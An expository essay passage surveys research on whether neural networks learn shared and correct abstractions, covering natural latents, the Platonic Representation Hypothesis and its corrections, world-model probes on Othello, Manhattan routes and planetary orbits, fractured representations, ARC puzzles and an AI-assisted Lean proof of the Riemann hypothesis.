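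Wentworth and Lorell prove that any latent that mediates determines any latent that is redundant, because both batches contain the redundant information and they share information only through the mediator. The theorem also covers approximate cases. If the error is ε₁ for mediation and ε₂ for redundancy, someone who knows the mediator has at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about the redundant latent. For the coin, ε₁ is 0 and ε₂ is 0.058 bits, so knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits, nearly all of it from coins that are almost fair.

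The result depends on how we divide the flips. If the parts were single flips instead of batches, the redundancy condition would fail badly, because one flip gives very little information about the bias.

### What the theorem guarantees

If Alice uses a natural latent and Bob's latent also mediates, then Alice's latent is a function of Bob's, so anyone who knows the value of Bob's can work out Alice's.

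Only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob might use X₁ itself as his latent, remembering every flip in the first batch. This mediates trivially, since someone who knows X₁ has nothing left to learn about it. The guarantee therefore holds for Alice's latent only if X₁ alone determines it and, by the same argument, only if X₂ alone does, which together make up the redundancy condition.

The translation may work in only one direction. Bob's list of flips gives a good estimate of the coin's bias, but nobody could reconstruct the list from the bias. If both learners use natural latents, each can translate the other's latents into its own.

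The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob already make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, although they may disagree about other things. It also assumes that they divide the world into the same parts, and that Alice's and Bob's latents each explain everything those parts have in common. Some pairs of observations have no natural latent, and the theorem does not show that a learner will choose one where it exists. Wentworth and Lorell expect systems with limited capacity to do so, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates, but they offer this as an intuition, not a result.

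So the theorem is about translating between successful predictors. It does not show that two learners who start with different data will come to agree.

### Objections and answers

In March 2023, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) criticized Wentworth's earlier results in detail in *Natural Abstractions*. So did Nate Soares, who had independently hoped for a theory of this kind. The results applied only in the limit of infinitely many variables or infinite distance, and that limit can discard the summaries people use. For example, a gear's rotation matters to someone standing a few feet away but not to anyone in another galaxy. Soares asked what he could learn about windows from a theorem about infinitely many variables, since there are only finitely many windows. Wentworth accepted the criticism, and the 2025 theorem largely answers it, because its error bounds apply to finite cases such as two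 batches of 1,000 flips.

The dependence on how we divide the world is harder to remove. Suppose two particles always stay within a metre of each other, about ten metres either to the left or to the right of a post. The position of either particle shows which side they are both on. But physicists often describe a pair by its centre and the distance between its members, and the distance does not show the side. So information about the side is redundant under the first description but not the second. Wentworth answered that physics acts locally, which gives us strong reason to divide the world into local regions. Jenner was not convinced, because describing particles by their centre of mass is also reasonable. The 2025 paper explicitly assumes agreement on the parts, which leaves the question open.

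Chan and colleagues also pointed out that information theory doesn't account for how a learner stores information. Bob's latent might be a scrambled version of Alice's that would take longer than the age of the universe to unscramble. Each latent would still determine the other, but Alice could never use Bob's. Wentworth agreed with this too. The 2025 theorem still guarantees only that some function translates between the latents, and Sutter and colleagues' lookup tables show that this guarantee can mean very little without a limit on the function's complexity.

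Soares's deepest objection was that the mathematics assumed small summaries are common, and that why they are common most needed explaining. He guessed that any definition loose enough to include windows would yield a vast number of natural abstractions, and that a mind's design, training and goals would determine which ones it noticed. His guess challenges the claim that different minds converge on the same abstractions, and only experiments can settle the question. In 2023 Chan and colleagues criticised Wentworth's programme for running few experiments, and described the results from other research as mixed. Image networks often develop similar circuits, but small networks trained on the same algebraic task had learned different representations, even with the same architecture and order of examples.

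### Comparing pictures with captions

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) made the best-known empirical claim of convergence in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They proposed that networks trained on different data for different purposes "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's prisoners, who see only shadows on a cave wall, and on this view a photograph and its caption are like two shadows of the same event.

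It is not obvious how to compare a network that sees only pictures with one that reads only text, since their activations have no units in common. Huh and colleagues compared neighbours instead:

1. Take 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions.
2. For each picture, find the ten others whose activations in the image network are most similar.
3. For each caption, find the ten most similar captions in the same way, using the language model.
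4. Count how many of the ten match, divide by ten and average over all 1,024 pairs.

Identical representations score 1 and unrelated ones about 0.01. The image network DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA score 0.135, which means they share between one and two neighbours in ten. That is low, but well above chance. Huh and colleagues reported that better language models scored higher, and took this as a sign of convergence.

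### Corrections to the measurements

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some similarity measures give larger networks higher scores even when there is no similarity. One is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two networks arrange a whole set of inputs. If two networks represent each of n inputs with d random numbers, their expected CKA is about d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, this is about 0.11 when the width d is 128 and 0.8 when it is 4,096. Researchers also tend to report the best match between any two layers, and deeper networks have more pairs of layers, so they are more likely to get a high score by chance.

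They corrected for this by repeatedly shuffling the captions, so that they no longer matched the pictures, and repeating the whole procedure each time. A real score counts only to the extent that it exceeds a threshold set above 95% of the shuffled scores. If that threshold is 0.5, a score of 0.6 becomes (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.2. After this correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA with image networks fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between ability and shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which things are close to which, but not on the distances between them.

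The standard for "close" was loose, because ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the nearest 1%, and in so small a collection, as Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Back into Plato's Cave*, even the nearest neighbour may not be very similar. When they searched 15 million pictures and captions, the score for DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008. For a picture of a car and its caption, the image network's nearest neighbour might now be a car in the same pose, while the language model's might be a caption about the same make. Pairs of image networks, or of language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. The score for pictures and captions stayed stable if the number of neighbours grew with the collection, so that it always covered the nearest 1%.

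Captions leave out most of what is in a picture, which might explain the disagreement. Koepke and colleagues wrote much longer captions, but agreement stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. Even then, image networks and language models agreed about the full ranking of which pictures were most alike only 51 to 58% as well as two image networks did.

They also extended the comparison to 55 language models. The upward trend did not continue among newer models when they measured ability by tests of knowledge and reasoning, though it partly continued for tests close to predicting the next word. They used only existing image networks, so better ones might still raise the ceiling.

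*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods to the overall arrangement, contrary to Gröger and colleagues, but weakens as the test requires closer agreement on distances. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming" but finds no consensus on what networks are converging to.

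The safest conclusion is that image networks and language models agree on broad categories. Both place cats nearer to dogs than to lorries, but they may disagree about which two cats are most alike. Such disagreement would be a bigger problem for the Platonic hypothesis than for Wentworth's, which requires only that learners share their summaries. However, we would also expect networks to pick up broad categories from people.

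### Shared designs, data and tasks

Some of the agreement between networks exists before training. *To Align or Not To Align* (2026) reports an average neighbour overlap of 0.83 between untrained image networks of the same design and about 0.54 between those of different designs. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), untrained language models had a CKA similarity of 0.864 and trained ones 0.612, so training made them less alike.

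Even random weights tend to turn similar inputs into similar activations, so two untrained networks can represent the same photographs as similar when their pixels are similar. This effect cannot explain similarity between representations of pictures and text, because a photograph of a dog does not resemble the letters d, o and g. The similarity found between untrained networks also depends on the measure. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) compares the directions in which representations shift from one item to another, and finds almost no similarity between untrained networks.

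*Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) tested separately how shared data and shared tasks affect the similarity of small networks' representations. The more training examples two networks shared, the more similar their representations generally became. In other experiments, the networks all saw the same pictures, each containing a coloured shape and a digit, but learned different tasks. A network that named only the shape and one that named only the digit were less similar than two that named the shape, digit and colour.

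They measured how well the degree of overlap in training predicted the similarity of two networks' representations. The score was 0.360 for shared data, 0.566 for shared tasks and 0.747 when both increased together. The first two scores come from different sets of pictures, so their order may not mean much. The networks in each pair also had the same architecture, and even those with no training examples in common were trained on pictures from the same collection. Still, the second experiment supports Soares, because networks trained on exactly the same pictures formed different representations when their tasks differed.

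Large language models share much of their training text. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), the type of architecture predicted similarity better than the developer or the source of the data. Three of the four models reliably grouped words on related topics, but only one reliably grouped synonyms that looked different. The paper treats this as evidence that most of the models were tracking which words occur together more than what the words mean, though it leaves the question open.

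### From agreement to truth

Levins trusted a result shared by several models only if the models made different simplifications. Networks trained on the same books do not meet that condition. For example, networks trained on medieval optics books would all reproduce the errors in Ptolemy's table of refraction, however many networks were compared.

Agreement between networks can be weak evidence for a claim when the networks share a source. Suppose they agree on the claim 95% of the time if the source is right about it, and 90% of the time if the source is wrong. Their agreement then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06.

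Comparing image networks with text networks helps separate the effect of shared data from that of a shared world, because the two kinds of network have almost no training data in common. But people chose what to photograph and what to write about, so human interests influenced both. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* acknowledges that fully independent training data is unattainable for today's largest models, and that nobody has yet separated the two effects.

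Philosophical critics also object to the idea that representations converge on reality itself. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align, but argues that they cannot converge to the underlying events, because those events are not a representation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests a more modest version, in which networks converge on a statistical model of whatever produces their observations. This seems a fair reading of the original claim, and it makes the question testable, because the world and the habits of writers together produce a language model's observations.

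Each explanation of the agreement makes a different prediction.

| Source of agreement | What we should find | A possible experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Networks of the same design agree before training | Compare different designs before and after training |
| Data | Networks agree on their sources' mistakes | Put the same false claim in the data of some networks and not others |
| Task | Networks with different goals disagree about the same data | Keep the pictures and change the labels |
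| World | Agreement survives changes of design, data and task | Train networks on separate instruments in a simulated world, then change its laws |

In 2021, Wentworth proposed an experiment similar to the last one, training learners in a simulated environment with known abstractions to see whether they find those abstractions. One network could receive only pictures and another only sounds, with no person deciding what to describe. But a programmer who built the simulation out of balls and gears would already have chosen the abstractions, as the designers of symbolic AI did. A better test would start with colliding particles and see whether the networks discover temperature, which nobody would have written into the program.

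## Whether learned models hold the right abstractions, from 2022

Different networks can learn the same abstraction even when it is wrong. To check whether a network has learned the right one, researchers need a system whose rules they already know, so since 2022 they have trained networks on board games, street maps and simulated planets. Their conclusions have often conflicted, partly because "right" can mean several things.

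### What "right" could mean

An abstraction might be right because it matches a concept that people use, because it matches what actually causes the data, or because it helps with new tasks. Two 2019 studies of image classifiers showed that an abstraction can meet one of these standards without meeting another. Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the outline of one thing with the surface of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People called that picture a cat, but the networks of the time usually called it an elephant. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a classifier mistake a dog, for example, for a cat. They labelled the altered photographs with the mistaken answers and trained a new network only on these. It still classified ordinary photographs far better than chance, so it must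 have learned patterns that people cannot see but that do distinguish cats from dogs in photographs.

Philosophers disagree in a similar way about understanding. *Machine understanding*, a 2026 review by Chen, Grimm and colleagues in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, divides accounts of it into two families. On model-based accounts, a system understands something because of what it has inside, such as an accurate representation of how the thing's parts depend on one another. On ability-based accounts, it understands because of what it can do. Some philosophers also require the right causal history or conscious experience.

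The review compares two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls. LOOK-UP stores measured distances, and EQUATION computes d = ½gt². The measurements reflect air resistance, which the formula leaves out, so LOOK-UP scores higher on a test, 83% to 76%. But if its table has entries only for two and three seconds, LOOK-UP can't predict the distance at 2.5 seconds, while EQUATION gives 30.6 metres. EQUATION can therefore also rank higher on an ability-based account, if the test includes times missing from the table. On a model-based account, it can rank higher without any test, because the formula states how distance depends on time.

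In practice, each view needs the other. We would hesitate to say that someone understood gravity if they had the right law in their head but kept misapplying it. No finite test covers every situation a system may meet, so there is also reason to examine how the system works internally.

### A board inside the network

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, looked inside a network trained on Othello, a game in which players take turns placing black or white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs change colour. The network received only lists of moves, such as "C5", from 20 million random games, without the rules, the shape of the board or the colour of any disc.

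The trained network's top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memory could not explain this accuracy. Li and colleagues left out of the training data every game that opened with a particular one of the four possible first moves, a quarter of all possible games, and the error rate on the full range of games was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to read the state of each square from the activations. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, which was not much better than they did on a network with random weights. A probe with an extra layer was wrong only 1.7% of the time, compared with 26% on the random network.

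To check that the network used this information, the researchers changed its activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square, then compared the network's next moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 cases, the network averaged 0.12 errors, counting both illegal moves and missed legal ones, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. The method worked equally well on boards that no legal game can reach, so the network could not have memorized them from past games.

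Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the linear probes had failed because they looked for "black" and "white", whereas the network encoded "mine" and "my opponent's". Suppose +1 stands for black to move and −1 for white to move, and a disc counts as +1 if it belongs to the player about to move and −1 otherwise. The disc's colour is then the product of the two numbers, which a linear probe can't compute because it only takes weighted sums. The network predicts moves for both sides, and the rules are the same for both once discs are described as "mine" or "my opponent's", so this abstraction suits its task better than the one the researchers had looked for.

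### A map of Manhattan

Checking whether a model makes legal moves can be a weak test of whether it tracks the board. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the board makes a legal move more than 99% of the time.

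They trained networks on taxi rides through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. Each ride was recorded as a start, a destination and a list of directions, such as "north, east". One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with varying traffic, and a third from random wandering. All three chose a legal next turn nearly 100% of the time, and the network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips.

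Two routes to the same corner, with the same destination, should allow the same continuations. Vafa and colleagues' compression test measured how often this held for the networks. They also forced detours by replacing some of the networks' turns with the legal turn the networks rated least likely. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) later counted how many intersections they could read reliably from the activations.

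| Routes in the training data | Compression score (1 is perfect) | Valid routes with detours at 10% of turns | Intersections readable with at least 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 6% | 12.7% |
| Shortest, with varying traffic | 0.05 | 4% | 17.1% |
| Random | 0.50 | 100% | 99.6% |

Even the third network did badly when Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from its routes. The map had streets that ran in impossible directions and needed flyovers to cross other streets. To check whether a few mistakes could have produced this, they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, and the resulting map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the network's own map was incoherent. Chen and colleagues cited the result as a challenge to the idea that such networks have model-based understanding, and the Othello study as evidence for that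 idea.

But a driver with a perfect map can still take wrong turns if they are mistaken about where they are. Beckmann and colleagues showed that something like this had happened in the network trained on random routes. When they replaced the activations that encoded its position with those for another corner, it usually made the turn that led to the destination from that corner. They also traced its streets by putting in the activations for one intersection, supplying a turn and checking which intersection's activations strengthened most. The correct intersection ranked first for 77% of streets and in the top five for 93%. The network also encoded the direction of the destination. Without this encoding, it still made legal turns but seldom reached distant places.

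Superposition caused the trouble. The network stored about 4,500 intersections in a space where 244 dimensions accounted for 90% of the variation, so their directions overlapped, like those of the five features in the pentagon. This did little harm on familiar rides, which typically began about 9 moves from the destination, but the rides used to reconstruct the map typically began 32 moves away. Late in a long ride that was still far from its destination, the signal for the current intersection weakened, and the signal for another intersection sometimes became stronger. The network then made a turn that was legal at that other intersection. Often the turn was legal at the current intersection too, because intersections with the same legal turns were stored in similar directions.

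When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct position after every move, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. Much of the compression failure remained, which they attribute mainly to difficult continuations, because in every pair of routes they inspected, both led to activations for the correct corner.

So the 2024 conclusion was wrong about the network trained on random routes but seems broadly right about the other two. The network that found the shortest route 97% of the time had a compass but little resembling a complete map. This may be because it was trained only on efficient routes, which contain little information about the streets they avoid.

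### The inductive bias probe

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, proposed a test called an inductive bias probe, which doesn't require looking inside the model. A learner with only a few examples has to fill in the rest, and how it does so reveals its inductive bias. Someone who thinks in terms of Newton's laws will extend a few measurements differently from someone who has only memorized orbits.

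1. Train a network on an ordinary prediction task. In the simplest case, a counter starts on the first of five squares and moves left, moves right or stays put, and the network predicts the next move.
2. Decide what the state of this world is. Here it is the counter's square. "Right" and "right, right, left" both end on square 2, so they lead to the same state.
3. Give every state a label, 0 or 1, at random.
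4. Train a copy of the network further on 100 labelled sequences, then ask it to label new ones.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with new random labels, 100 times in all, starting each time from the original network.
6. Compare the answers. If the network treats the square as what matters, it will always give "right" and "right, right, left" the same label. Across the repetitions, it will often give different labels to sequences that end on different squares.

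Step 4 may have no correct answer, because the examples may not include a particular state. The probe measures only whether the answers respect the states.

On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer trained on the five squares scored 0.48 for treating identical states alike and 0.68 for telling different states apart. A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 and 0.62. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84, so by this measure training on Othello had not helped.

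The trained networks tended to group states that allowed the same next moves. For example, squares 2, 3 and 4 all allow every move, and two different Othello boards can have the same legal moves. This is a sensible way to simplify a board if the only task is to predict one legal move. By Woodward's test, the details it leaves out are irrelevant to that task but matter for others.

The probe may be too harsh, however. Random labels favour a learner that treats every board as unrelated to every other, whereas in most real tasks similar boards should get similar answers. Learning Othello did teach the network something useful about the board: when Vafa and colleagues trained the transformers to say whether black or white had more discs, the one that had learned Othello got 96% right and the untrained one 75%.

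### Planets without gravity

In their best-known experiment, they trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in new orbits. They then gave it some examples of the force on a planet and trained it to predict the rest. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them.

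The transformer predicted the forces poorly. Vafa and colleagues used the formula-finding program PySR to look for the law behind its predictions, and got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. A simple program with access to the true masses, positions and velocities predicted the forces well from the same examples, and PySR recovered Newton's law from its predictions every time. The examples were therefore good enough, and the errors came from the transformer.

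They also gave a smaller version of the test to three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). They gave each model a planet's positions and ten values of the force, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. In the published example, multiplying the force by the square of the distance gives 0.0212 for both values shown, a regularity that BACON's simple rules were designed to find. Newton's law was certainly in the models' training text, so they failed to apply an abstraction they could have stated.

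### From Kepler to Newton

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) asked why the transformer had failed and made three changes to its design and training.

Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given the original network each interval as a separate word instead of a number. Neighbouring intervals therefore started out unrelated, and the network learned only roughly which ones were close together. Liu and colleagues found that it encoded a circular orbit as four fuzzy clouds. A network that cannot measure distances accurately is unlikely to find a law about distance. Liu and colleagues gave their own network the coordinates as plain numbers.

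That let small errors build up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Vafa and colleagues had also tried plain numbers and found they worked less well than intervals. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the positions during training, which taught the network to recover from its own errors. With that change, plain numbers gave the better predictions.

The network still didn't learn Newton's law until the researchers shortened its memory. When it could use 100 past positions, its activations encoded the shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly (R² of 0.998, where 1 is perfect) and the force less well (about 0.9). When it could use only two, they encoded the force with an R² of 0.999 and the ellipse with about 0.9. Shortening the memory changed the network's method from fitting a curve and continuing it, as Kepler did, to using the force, as Newton did.

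A planet in a circular orbit shows why two positions are enough to predict the next one. Suppose the units of distance and time are chosen so that the orbit has a radius of 1 and gravity's pull at that distance is also 1. The planet was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0), one time step of 0.2 later. Without gravity it would continue in a straight line to (1.020, 0.199). Gravity moves it towards the sun by 0.2² × 1, or 0.04, which puts it at (0.980, 0.199), correct to three decimal places. The calculation needs the force but no earlier positions. A network given only two positions can hardly predict the next one without calculating something like the force, while a network given a hundred can.

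This is a good explanation of the earlier failure, but it is weaker evidence that networks can discover Newton's law. The strength of the sun's gravity was the same in every orbit, so the network never had to learn how force depends on mass, something that Vafa and colleagues' test required. Liu and colleagues read the force with linear probes but did not intervene on the network to check that it used the force. They also chose a memory of two steps because they knew that Newton's law is a second-order equation, in which the current and previous steps determine the next. People supplied part of the discovery, as they did with BACON, though much less of it.

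The network that worked like Kepler predicted more accurately, and its abstraction was correct for its data, since a single planet around a fixed sun does move in an ellipse. That abstraction would fail if another star passed close by, a case Newton's law would handle by adding one more force. Which abstraction is right therefore depends on which changes it has to handle, and a developer can't tell from low error on familiar orbits which of the two a network has learned.

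### Two networks that draw the same skull

Networks with identical outputs can also differ internally. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the position of a pixel and gives its colour, so the picture shows all of the network's outputs. Each neuron's activation at every pixel can also be drawn as a picture.

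The first network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing which ones would have offspring. Most of its neurons showed orderly, symmetrical patterns, with separate neurons for features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing a single weight could make the mouth taller or close one eye. Kumar and colleagues gave the second network the same layout but random starting weights, then trained it in the usual way to copy the skull. Its inner patterns were a patchwork, and symmetry appeared only in the final output. Changing a weight distorted the skull in meaningless ways.

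A network can draw a symmetric skull by building in the symmetry or by learning each side separately. Let x be the distance to the right of the skull's centre line, negative on the left. A neuron that computes e^(−x²) gives 0.78 at both 0.5 and −0.5, so anything that later neurons compute from this value alone will be the same on both sides. Another network could use separate sets of neurons for the left and right sides, which training makes match. It would draw the same picture, but changing one set would not change the other.

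Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of structure a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because one concept is split among several unconnected mechanisms, and entangled because things that should be independent affect one another. They suspect that large models have it too. In one of their examples, GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but got 10 every time it added 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. They admit that such errors become rarer in larger models, but argue that the fracture may remain after the errors have gone.

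The comparison is vivid, but the case is unusual. A network trained on a single picture of a skull sees no other skulls, so its training doesn't reward a general concept of one. Picbreeder's users probably did reward such a concept, because they kept choosing networks whose offspring looked interesting to people. The tidy network may have human concepts because of that selection.

There is also evidence that ordinary training can produce tidy structure. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) generated text from five hidden processes and merged their outputs into a single symbol, so nothing in the text showed that there were five. A network would need 3⁵ − 1, or 242, dimensions to track all the combinations together, but only 5 × 2, or 10, to track each process separately. The trained transformers ended up using about 10, even when they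 had room for all 242. When the processes were not independent, the networks still treated them as independent at first and added dimensions later. The data in these experiments consisted of a few simple parts, and it is an open question how much of ordinary language does.

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, tested whether more regular structure has practical benefits. They trained a second network to compress the first one's activations, and rewarded the first for making them easy to compress. On division with a modulus of 97, the first network needed about one-twelfth as many training steps to solve new problems as a standard network, which also learned to solve them eventually. At least on this task, more regular structure accompanied faster learning, though the extra training signal may have helped in other ways.

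### Puzzles solved by the wrong rule

In 2019 François Chollet published ARC, a set of puzzles meant to test abstraction directly. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Programs did badly for years, until OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% in December 2024 using a great deal of computing power.

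A correct grid doesn't show which rule produced it. Suppose the intended rule is "keep the largest shape", and the largest shape in every example happens to have the colour with the highest code number. "Keep the colour with the highest number" then fits the examples equally well, and may also give the right answer for the new grid. In 2025 Claas Beger and colleagues, including Melanie Mitchell, one of the developers of Copycat, asked models and people to solve a simpler set of puzzles and state their rules. Each puzzle tested a basic concept, such as inside and outside. When the grids came as text, the best models matched people's accuracy, but more often than people they gave unintended rules that happened to work. When the grids came as images, the models' accuracy fell sharply, yet many of their stated rules were the intended ones. In those cases the models stated the right rule but failed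 to apply it, much as the taxi network had a map but lost track of its position.

A weakness of the study is that the rule a person or model states may not be the rule that produced the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, incorrectly described how it had done a sum. An unintended rule is also wrong only by the first meaning of "right", which is matching human concepts. To show that it is a worse rule, researchers have to change the puzzle so that the intended and unintended rules give different answers, for instance by giving the largest shape a colour with a low number.

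### What a proof shows

These failures have to be weighed against what the strongest models now do. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

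LOOK-UP could not have done this. The proof also covers a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. The function in Riemann's hypothesis starts from the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and the others multiply its terms by a repeating pattern of numbers. For example, the pattern 1, 0, −1, 0 gives 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − …, which is used to study how primes split between those that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 and those that leave 3. There are infinitely many of these functions, so no finite proof can treat them one at a time. It has to use something they share and leave out the rest, which is abstraction of a very high order by the ability-based standard.

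Some mathematical results need much less abstraction than others. In 1769 Euler conjectured that at least five fifth powers are needed to add up to another fifth power. In 1966 a computer search disproved this by finding that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵, but it did not reveal any new idea. If AI systems mostly found counterexamples like this, their success might reflect fast searching more than abstraction. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, published by the LessWrong user djbinder in December 2026, found no support for that suspicion. Among the 300 most discussed open problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the results from AI and a quarter of human results over the past decade. The gap is small, and some counterexamples take great ingenuity, while some proofs are mostly drudgery, such as the 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem, which relied on a computer to check well over a thousand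 cases. But the count shows that AI's results are not unusually biased towards the kind that search alone could find.

It is harder to say whose abstractions these are. Alpöge guided the approach until near the end, when, by his account, Claude got far ahead of him. Claude had also learned from mathematical writing, which contains concepts that people developed over centuries. Still, Claude learned to use those concepts well enough to prove something new, which the orbit network, with only lists of coordinates, never came close to doing.

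The small experiments therefore don't establish a limit on what large models can learn. They remain the best evidence for a narrower point, that we can't tell from a model's successful predictions which abstraction produced them. This problem is harder to notice in mathematics than in most fields, because a computer can reject every failed attempt and keep the one that works. Taxi drivers and doctors have no such checker. A model that is brilliant at proofs might still rely on a poor abstraction of a patient, and nobody could infer this from the proofs.

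A checked proof can also be fractured in Kumar and colleagues' sense. Lean would accept a proof that proved the same fact separately in forty places, just as the picture of the skull looked perfect whichever network drew it. A proof of 76,000 lines appeared five days after the first version and was more than 200 times shorter. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed both proofs by computer. So most of the original proof's length was unnecessary, and the shorter version is a much better place to look for ideas.

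It is not yet clear whether mathematicians will find new concepts in the proof, since it was only two weeks old at the beginning of December. The question is easy to investigate, at least in Lean, because every definition has a name and the computer can list each place that uses it. A definition that much of the proof depends on, and that people had not thought of before, would be a good candidate. Stronger evidence would come later, if mathematicians used it to solve problems unrelated to Riemann's.
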